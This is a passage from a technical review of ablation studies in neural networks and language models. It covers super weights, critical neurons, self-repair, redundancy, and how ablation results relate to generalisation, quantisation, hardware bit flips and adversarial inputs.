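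Rescaling explains part of the pattern. In the example above, halving the large coordinate from 1,000 to 500 still leaves it at about 45 after rescaling, so the input to the attention heads would barely change. But reducing it to 300 also leaves it at about 45, and the models collapsed at that factor of 0.3. Perhaps several blocks build up the massive activation in turn, and later blocks add to it only if earlier ones have made it large enough. Su and colleagues observed a gradual build-up across three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is consistent with this idea but does not test it.

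There is more direct evidence for super experts and super weights than for critical neurons. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations disappeared, and they report that the attention sinks also collapsed. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75%. Qin and colleagues leave the connection between their critical neurons and attention sinks to future work.

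After removing the super weight from Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues tried to repair the model by restoring the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from about 35% to 50%, which they count as recovering about 42% of the loss. Perplexity was still 721, compared with 5.67 for the intact model. On two of the seven tasks, the repaired model's scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place. This is surprising for a model so badly damaged and may be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the repair recovered about 31% of the loss. Massive activations therefore explain some of the damage from removing a super weight, but probably less than half. The weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, and the repair did not restore those values.

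This account may also apply to hubs, since coordinates that spike together at the first token rank as hubs in a correlation graph. Some of the hubs that Zheng and colleagues set to zero in Qwen2.5 may have been coordinates with massive activations. To check, one could leave out the first token when computing the correlations, or remove the hubs everywhere except at the tokens with massive activations. If the collapse disappeared, it would have been caused by losing a few large constants rather than well-connected units.

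The newest models in these experiments, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, so it is unclear whether 2026 models have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues proposed giving attention layers a learned bias that would serve the same function as massive activations. A model trained that way might not develop massive activations, and might also lose less performance when a few units fail.

### Why activation size finds these units only sometimes

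Qin and colleagues compared their noise score with other ways of ranking units in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Zeroing up to 1,000 units chosen by activation size or gradient size raised perplexity only modestly. They conclude that activation size fails to identify critical neurons. This seems to conflict with the results of Ji and colleagues, who destroyed several models' ability to answer questions by removing the most consistently active units.

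It conflicts even more directly with a study of models that describe images, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which ranked the units of LLaVA-1.5-7B by activation size alone. Zeroing either the top four down-projection outputs or the top five outputs of the gate projection, which controls how active each hidden unit is, was enough to raise perplexity several thousandfold. The same units caused the collapse for all ten types of object in the images. In each case, some were in layer 1 and the others in layer 30 of 32, counting from zero.

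The most likely explanation is that the studies define "activation size" differently. Suppose one unit has the value 1,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and 0 at the rest, while another has the value 2 throughout. The first unit ranks below the second by average (1 versus 2) but far above it by maximum (1,000 versus 2). Yu and colleagues and Su and colleagues both searched for extreme values and found parts whose removal does great damage. Qin and colleagues do not specify whether they used an average or a maximum.

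The result also depends on which units are ranked together. Lu and colleagues ranked the units in each type of component separately. If the whole network were ranked at once, units from components with generally large activations could fill the first 1,000 places and leave out the few units that matter.

Perplexity may also have understated the damage, as it did for Qwen3-8B in Ji and colleagues' experiment. Qin and colleagues compared the rankings by perplexity alone, so their results don't rule out that removing the most active units made their models useless for answering questions.

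The noise score partly measures activation size. If noise reduces a unit's activation from 1,000 to 100, its score is 900. A unit that falls from 1 to 0.1 changes by the same proportion but scores only 0.9. Qin and colleagues argue that critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but doesn't show whether the activations are unusually large. Dividing each unit's score by its average or maximum activation would be a more relevant check.

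The choice of ranking also makes it harder to compare LLaVA with InstructBLIP, the second model in the study by Lu and colleagues. InstructBLIP collapsed only after they had zeroed at least 1,200 gate units or 1,000 down-projection outputs. For nine of the ten types of object, collapse took no more than 3,100, but for pictures of trains it took more than 10,000. They describe InstructBLIP as more robust, but they ranked its units by activation multiplied by gradient, and a unit with an enormous activation can score low if the gradient at its current value is close to zero.

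InstructBLIP's language model is a further-trained version of Llama-7B, which collapses when one particular weight, called a super weight, is removed. Yu and colleagues found that further training on instructions left super weights in the same places in the models they checked, so InstructBLIP probably has the same weak point. This is a reason to suspect the ranking, because ranking by activation size might find that weak point within a few units.

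Both models also deteriorated before they collapsed. As units were removed from LLaVA, the match between its descriptions and the images declined steadily and meaningless words appeared in the text, while perplexity barely changed. Perplexity then jumped when the fifth gate unit was removed. The sudden transition that Qin and colleagues report may therefore result partly from measuring only perplexity.

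### What a collapse does not show

Removing a part can show that it is necessary without showing what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console and disabled its transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

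Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it depends on the missing operation. This is also true of the 1,560 transistors that all three games depend on, so they do not contain the games. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to label a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stops only Donkey Kong.

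Similar caution applies to claims about critical neurons and super weights. Qin and colleagues conclude that critical neurons control core language processing, because every task fails without them. But every task would also fail if these neurons processed no language and only supplied constant values that every attention layer needs.

Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight made common words and punctuation more likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. They infer that super weights suppress such words. But a model that could no longer use the preceding text would also predict the most frequent words, whatever the removed weight normally does.

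Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game. The equivalent for a language model is to measure one internal step instead of the final output. For example, one could remove every set of three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then all four, and record how much attention goes to the first token. If this attention sink remained after every removal of three neurons and disappeared only when all four were removed, that would be good evidence that the neurons work together to maintain it.

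## Reading a small effect: redundancy and compensation

A small drop in performance is weak evidence that a network makes no use of a unit. Switching off any one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct hardly changes its perplexity, yet the model collapses without all four. The unit may indeed be unused, but a small drop has four other common causes:

| Cause | What happens when the unit goes | How to detect it |
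| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare copy | Another unit already supplies the same signal, and one copy is enough | Remove both units |
| Self-repair | Later parts of the network change their output in the same run and make up for the loss | Hold the later parts at their normal outputs |
| Spread-out information | Many other units each hold a share of the information | Remove more and more units |
| Retraining | Further training has taught the remaining units to do the work | Measure the damage before retraining |

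### Two units with one job

Suppose a network's score depends on two units, A and B, and is 1 when the network works and 0 when it doesn't. One version of the network works with either unit, while another needs both.

| Units left in place | Score if either is enough | Score if the network needs both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

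If either of two units is enough for the network to do its task, removing one reduces performance by 0 and removing both reduces it by 1. If the network needs both units, removing either one reduces performance by 1. An experimenter who tested the units one at a time would conclude that both are useless in the first case and essential in the second.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Start with no units working, add them one by one in a random order, and record how much each unit raises the score when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

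φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(units before i, plus i) − v(units before i)]

Here v is the score with only the listed units working. If either unit is enough, A adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. If the network needs both, A adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and the same goes for B. The values always add up to the full score, so the credit is shared fairly, but they hide which kind of pair it is. Comparing the joint removal with the single removals does distinguish them:

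interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B

The result is +1 if either unit is enough, −1 if the network needs both, and 0 if each unit contributes independently of the other.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied Shapley values to whole networks, including to search for units responsible for predictions biased against minorities. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) likewise treats the units as players in a game and picks out those whose value exceeds a threshold. Calculating the values exactly requires scoring every subset of units, and 10,000 units have about 10³⁰¹⁰ subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou developed an algorithm to estimate them. They recommend using the values alongside other tools.

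Even testing every pair is slow. A layer of 10,000 units has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. At one evaluation per second, testing them all would take about 19 months, and testing every group of three would take about 5,300 years.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues removed units singly and in pairs from a 20-unit layer of a network that reads handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two separate removals combined. After losing one such pair, the network misread more than half of the 6s, although it had read the same images correctly after losing either unit alone. Four of the 20 units had little effect when removed singly, and Meyes and colleagues suggest deleting them to shrink the network.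 The pair results are a reason to test removing all four together first, in case they compensate for one another.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports both patterns in groups of attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, removing the five most involved heads reduced the models' benefit from repetition by only 4.7% and 3.6%, which the paper attributes to compensation. In four other models, the five heads mattered on their own. The damage from removing them and the damage from removing the rest of the group added up to much more than the damage from removing the whole group, as in the network that needs both units.

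### Direct and total effect

A spare copy does the same thing whether or not its partner is present. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change what they do. To detect this, researchers look at a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Adding 0.69 to a token's logit doubles its odds. They then compare two effects of replacing a part's output:

direct effect = logit with the part replaced and every other part held at its normal output − normal logit

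total effect = logit with the part replaced and later parts free to respond − normal logit

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, so it would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

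In a transformer, one can calculate a part's direct effect without a second run. The residual stream is the sum of all the parts' outputs, so each part's contribution to the final logit can be calculated separately if the final rescaling of the vector is held fixed.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on the task about John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda also used. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these other heads backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda later found that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text too, even when no heads are disabled.

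In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output from another prompt, using 15 other prompts in turn, and recorded how every later layer's contribution changed. They repeated this for every attention layer and feed-forward block.

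For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of an input they may need. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual to the model's original answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the leading token, also reduced it less when an attention layer that supported that token was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

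Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units. The Chinchilla model compensated even though its training included no dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and repeated the experiment on several other models. For many heads in later layers, the model showed self-repair, though this was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction. An average over many tokens can therefore hide both large losses and gains.

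### Self-repair as a side effect of ablation

Some self-repair needs no response from any other head or unit. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit when nothing else responds:

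change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's function.

This rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing the head reduced the scale every time, while resampling reduced it 91% of the time. Hub tests that use only zeros may therefore understate a unit's contribution as well as overstate it.

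### Compensation that is already there before the damage

Rushing and Nanda also found feed-forward units that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is missing. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit drops by only 0.3. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 units, the unit that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The units involved varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

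Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that appear to compensate were already opposing the removed signal, and that ablation merely releases them. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, they found one or two hidden units that account for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

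Instead of simply removing these core units, they changed the units' activations in steps. A setting λ of 1 means the normal activation, −1 means the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 means the midpoint. At each step, they measured the contribution of later units, and of fixed combinations of units, to the right verdict. They found that a straight line described most of the responses:

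E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5 for some later unit. In normal running (λ = 1), the unit contributes −0.3, which works against the right verdict. It contributes +0.2 at the midpoint and +0.7 when the core signal reverses. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, including when nothing is damaged, but an experimenter who compared only the first two figures might conclude that a backup had switched on.

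Of the 81 later units and combinations, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at intermediate settings reasonably well. In the name task with GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was much higher, but the tasks and measures differ.

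This is good evidence that some apparent backups are in fact constantly opposing other components, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. The researchers chose their candidates because the weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, and almost any smooth response looks roughly linear over a short range. Three of the ten heads in the name task also did not fit the pattern.

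A related pattern occurs between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer just added, even without ablation. When they removed one layer's contribution from the input to the next, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, most strongly in earlier layers. They warn that this response may have a different cause from the normal reversals. Results from GPT-2 support their caution, because it shows self-repair but not the reversals.

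### Less repair in larger models

The amount of self-repair can also depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the name task. They zeroed more and more of the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits. The measure was the right name's logit minus the other name's:

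| Measure | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppression of the right name in normal running | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Direct contribution lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Damage left at the output | none (a gain of 0.05) | 0.38 |

Both models contain attention heads that normally suppress the correct name. These heads suppress it more strongly in the smaller model, so their suppression can fall further when the signal weakens. This reduction in suppression offset about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and just over 10% in the larger one. Other attention heads also responded less strongly in the larger model.

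Repair can hide partial damage too. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. The comparison between small and large models shows that a harmless ablation in a small model does not reliably predict the effect of the same ablation in a large one. It covers only one task and a few kinds of head, so it does not show that large models repair less in general.

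### Testing every subset of a small group

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for units that matter to the same predictions, to avoid testing millions of arbitrary combinations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and scored each hidden unit in the feed-forward blocks by its activation times the gradient. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring units in each layer. They then linked units that appeared together in these sets much more often than chance would predict, and divided the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 units, which they call communities.

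They then tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. Each test zeroed units at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the normal prediction:

| Test | Units zeroed | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other feed-forward units in the same layers | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All feed-forward units in those layers, including the community | At least 0.7 |

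The last two tests left a few "always on" units in place, which rank near the top on over a fifth of prompts. Without the layer test, any group would seem sufficient in a layer that made no difference to the prediction. On 10.3% of prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. In a smaller comparison, real communities passed on 10% of prompts, and communities with shuffled members passed on about 3%.

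One community of six units in six layers makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing it gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random units usually had almost no effect. Keeping only these six units and four always-on ones, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Attention and all the other layers worked normally, so the six units are sufficient only for what those feed-forward blocks contribute.

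Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six units on 100 prompts where the full community had passed, with the rest of the six blocks still off apart from the always-on units:

| Community units kept | Mean divergence from the normal prediction |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the units in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the units in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
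| Only the unit in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 produces most of the community's effect when it is alone, but removing it from the full community makes almost no difference. The researchers call this "redundant voting", because the units contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. By contrast, removing one unit from a seven-unit community that copies names from earlier text raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. One language model can therefore contain both spare units and units that a whole group depends on.

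These results are among the clearest evidence of redundancy between single units in a language model, but they cover only one model, and the tests cannot detect groups that work across several tokens. The tests also replaced activations only with zeros, so some of the damage may come from the unusual activations this creates. For the "an" community, zeroing the six units did more damage (4.99) than zeroing nearly all the units in the same layers, including those six (3.15). The remaining units probably push the prediction in a wrong direction when the six are missing.

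### Information spread over many units

Removing a unit can also have little effect because many other units carry the same signal. Suppose 100 units each carry a signal with a strength of 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a later unit adds them up. The total signal is 100 and the noise is √100 = 10, so the signal is 10 times as strong as the noise. Removing one unit lowers that ratio to 9.95, and removing 75 lowers it to 5.

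All 100 units are in use, but switching off any one of them alone would probably have no visible effect. Unlike with a pair of spare copies, performance also doesn't fail suddenly at a particular point as more units are removed. The way to detect this kind of redundancy is to plot performance against the number of units removed, using many random orders of removal.

### Recovery through retraining

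If an experimenter retrains the network after removing units, the new score measures what the remaining units can learn to do. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They then retrained the network with some of its weights fixed. After one pass through the training images, the share of photographs with the right label among the network's top five guesses was within one percentage point of the original.

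They then repeatedly removed more filters and retrained the network. It recovered to within four points of its original score even with about 80% of the filters in one layer gone. Removing the filters hurt performance before retraining, so the network had clearly been using them. The recovery shows that the network can relearn with fewer filters, which is useful to someone who wants a smaller network. Recovery through retraining does not protect a network that loses units while it is running.

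### Evidence that a unit is dispensable

A unit is dispensable only for a particular network, task and tolerance, such as losing no more than half a percentage point of accuracy on a given test. Four results together would justify the claim:

- The total effect is small with zeros, the unit's own mean and resampled values, in every class or task of interest.
- The direct effect is small too. If it is large, the network uses the unit and something else makes up for its loss.
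- Removing the unit still costs little when other units are missing, especially those most likely to replace it.
- All of this holds without retraining.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a drop that would matter. If removing a unit changes none of 2,000 answers, one can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 0.15% of answers to similar questions. With only 100 questions, that limit would be about 3%.

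Looking for unknown substitutes by removing units at random takes fewer evaluations than testing every pair. The tester removes a random 10% of the other units, measures the score, then removes the unit of interest as well and measures again. If the unit has one spare copy, each random draw has a 10% chance of including it, so 50 draws would include it at least once 99.5% of the time. This takes 100 evaluations, compared with 9,999 to test the unit with every possible partner in a layer of 10,000. The method works only if the network can still do the task with 10% of its units missing. It is also much less reliable if the unit has two spare copies, because both have to be in the same draw, which would happen at least once in 50 draws only about 40% of the time.

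The units most likely to substitute for a hub in a correlation graph are those most strongly correlated with it, which are already known from the graph. If removing the hub alone has little effect, the next step is to remove it together with those units.

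## Whether surviving ablation predicts other kinds of robustness

Ablation results would be more useful if they also predicted how well a network performs with new data, faulty chips or hostile inputs. The evidence that they do is strongest for new data and weak for hostile inputs. Nearly all of it comes from removing units at random or one at a time, so it is only indirect evidence about removing highly connected units.

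### New data

A network can reach perfect accuracy on its training images by learning patterns that also hold for new images, or by memorising each image's label. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit should be more likely to damage a network that has memorised.

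To test this, they shuffled a varying share of the training labels, so that a network could fit those labels only by memorising them. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They then zeroed more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, because nothing can predict random labels for new ones. In all three cases, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster decline. (They chose zeros because means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, the reverse of the usual pattern in language models.)

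Random labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. For another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, they plotted accuracy against the number of units removed and measured the area under the curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. When they used it to choose among 48 random settings, the chosen network was on average about one percentage point less accurate than the best one available.

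This is good evidence that, among networks of similar design trained on the same images, those that withstand random ablation tend to do better on new images. However, the new images came from the same collections as the training images, so Morcos and colleagues did not establish whether the link holds for data from a different source.

A network trained with dropout can survive some ablation even when it has memorised its training data. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels kept almost all of their training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can store just enough copies of what it has memorised to survive dropout. Removing 10% of the units from a network trained with 30% dropout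 would therefore reveal little about whether it had memorised its training data.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fatal Brain Damage*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019) trained small networks on MNIST at ten dropout rates. Networks trained with more dropout withstood the loss of units better but had slightly higher error when intact. Training can therefore improve an ablation result without improving performance on new data.

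Morcos and colleagues also examined whether units that respond to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (μₘₐₓ + μₒₜₕₑᵣ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μₒₜₕₑᵣ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the negative correlation came mostly from early layers. Highly selective units were therefore no more important to overall performance than others. Zhou and colleagues later showed that this conclusion does not extend to accuracy on individual classes.

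### Scattered and concentrated damage

In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) compared removing units with removing individual weights in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In one layer at a time, they zeroed either a random share of the incoming weights or all the incoming weights and biases of a random share of the units. Every unit in a layer has the same number of incoming weights, so removing half the units removes as many of them as removing half the weights at random.

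Removing whole units did more damage than removing the same share of links, in every layer and at every share from 10% to 90%, except at 90% in the second layer. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a unit with half its links can still detect much of what it did before, whereas removing the whole unit may lose a feature that no other unit detects. How well a network tolerates losing scattered links therefore overstates how well it would cope with losing the same number of links from a few units.

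The effect of damage also depended on the layer. The intact network had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. Removing half of one layer's incoming links cut this to 26.9% for the first layer and 60.7% for the second, but it stayed at 70.8% or above for each of the next three. Two later layers, trained with dropout, could lose 80% of their links with less than a 5% drop in performance.

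*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* shows that the order of removal can matter even more. Its networks have three layers of 1,000 units with only 1% of the possible links. Removing the strongest links first brought accuracy to its minimum once 1–5% were gone (3–10% according to the paper's discussion). Removing the weakest first lowered accuracy only slightly, even with 80% gone. Random removal produced the gradual decline described earlier.

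The order of removal also affected which networks looked more robust. During training, some networks replaced deleted links at random, while others used a rule that predicts where links should be. Networks with random replacement withstood weakest-first removal better on all four image collections, but those with the prediction rule withstood random removal slightly better on three of the four. The researchers think this is because random replacement produced more medium and fairly large weights, so more useful links remain after the weakest are removed, but random removal also destroys more of them.

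### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights or units, usually starting with the least important. Hub ablation does the opposite, so a network, such as Zheng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, can fail a hub test and still be easy to prune.

Surviving hub removal is weak evidence that pruning would work. If the output depends most on the hubs, a network that still works without them can probably lose many other units too. But the network may have survived because the ranking missed the units that matter most. It is simpler to prune the network and measure the result before and after any retraining.

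Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which changes almost every weight slightly instead of changing a few completely. Cheney and colleagues tested something closer to this than ablation by adding random noise to every weight leading into one layer. Even when the noise had the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, performance dropped by less than 6% for any layer after the second. If a quantised layer has 16 evenly spaced levels covering eight standard deviations of its weights, the gap between levels is 8/15, or about 0.53 standard deviations. The typical rounding error is then 0.53/√12, or about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the noise.

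However, quantisation normally affects many layers together, and a few extreme weights can stretch the range and make the levels coarser for all the other weights. An error in a super weight could also matter far more than the same error elsewhere. Self-repair also hid most of the rounding damage in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the experiment covered only one small model and one task.

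### Hardware faults

High-energy particles and ageing chips can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error if it leaves no physical damage. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that such errors can make language models generate false statements. Soft errors are hard to trace because they may disappear when the computer repeats the calculation.

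Whereas zeroing a unit removes its value, flipping a bit substitutes another value, which may be enormous. A common 16-bit format, float16, represents most numbers with a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction f:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024)

The effect depends on which bit flips and on the original value:

| Change | 0.75 becomes | 1,000 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
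| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0.7505 | 1,000.5 |
| Sign bit flipped | −0.75 | −1,000 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 49,152 | 0.015 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a massive activation such as 1,000 reduces it to nearly zero, which is almost the same as ablation. The same flip turns an ordinary activation such as 0.75 into a huge number, which is a far larger change than ablation. Zeroing units can therefore identify some of the places where a flipped bit would be dangerous, but it misses units that are harmful only when their output becomes huge.

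El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, make the same distinction between a crashed unit, which sends zero, and a "Byzantine" unit, which sends an arbitrary value. They consider a network with one hidden layer and activations between 0 and 1. It can lose N units without exceeding a permitted error ε on any input if:

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / wₘₐₓ

Here ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and wₘₐₓ is the largest absolute weight from any hidden unit to the output. Each lost unit changes the output by at most wₘₐₓ, since its activation cannot exceed 1. If the permitted error is 0.10, the intact error is 0.04, and the largest weight is 0.02, the network can lose any three units.

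Losing units does the most damage when they have the largest outgoing weights and the input drives all their outputs close to 1. This is a theoretical reason to test units with large weights. But El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that no network, however many ablations it survives, can tolerate even one Byzantine unit (one that can send arbitrary values) if there is no limit on the values it can send.

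Experiments on language models support the distinction. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the weights and activations of three models across 13 tasks. Faults did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later, and flips in particular exponent bits caused the most severe errors in float16. An ablation normally affects the unit at every token, so it doesn't measure how the harm depends on when a fault occurs.

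The locations of the weak points overlap somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that layers that reduce the number of dimensions amplify errors, and most of the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found are in down-projections, which are layers of this kind. But early transformer blocks partly corrected the injected errors, whereas AlexNet's first layer was its most fragile. Weak points may therefore be in different places in different architectures or under different kinds of damage.

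Random-fault tests can also miss rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each trial flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%). When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these trials one at a time, they found single flips that were enough to cause a collapse.

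By a rough calculation, such bits could be very rare. The model's transformer layers contain about 85 million weights in their main matrices, or 680 million bits, so each trial would flip about 200,000 bits. If each collapse came from a single fatal bit, about 180 such bits would be enough to cause collapses in 5.2% of trials. A test that flipped one random bit at a time would then need nearly four million attempts, on average, to find one. Researchers who remove random units have the same difficulty finding a few critical neurons.

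The result also depends on which faults an experimenter considers realistic. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error-correcting codes handle memory faults and injects errors only into computed values, mostly in the higher bits, so its test would not cover the flips in OPT-125M's stored weights. Other faults occur during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates recurring faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that can distort weight updates unnoticed. Ablating a finished network does not test whether its training would have survived such faults.

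Ablation directly tests robustness to hardware faults when each unit is a separate physical component that fails by going silent. El Mhamdi and colleagues had brain-inspired chips of this kind in mind. Injecting bit flips is a better test for an ordinary graphics processor.

### Hostile and noisy inputs

Some researchers have looked for a connection between the units that matter most under ablation and those that hostile inputs affect most. Pravin and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, removed the filters in the first layer of image classifiers one at a time. They called a filter "fragile" if accuracy without it was below the average for all such removals, and "null" if accuracy was above the average. They then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

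δ = ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

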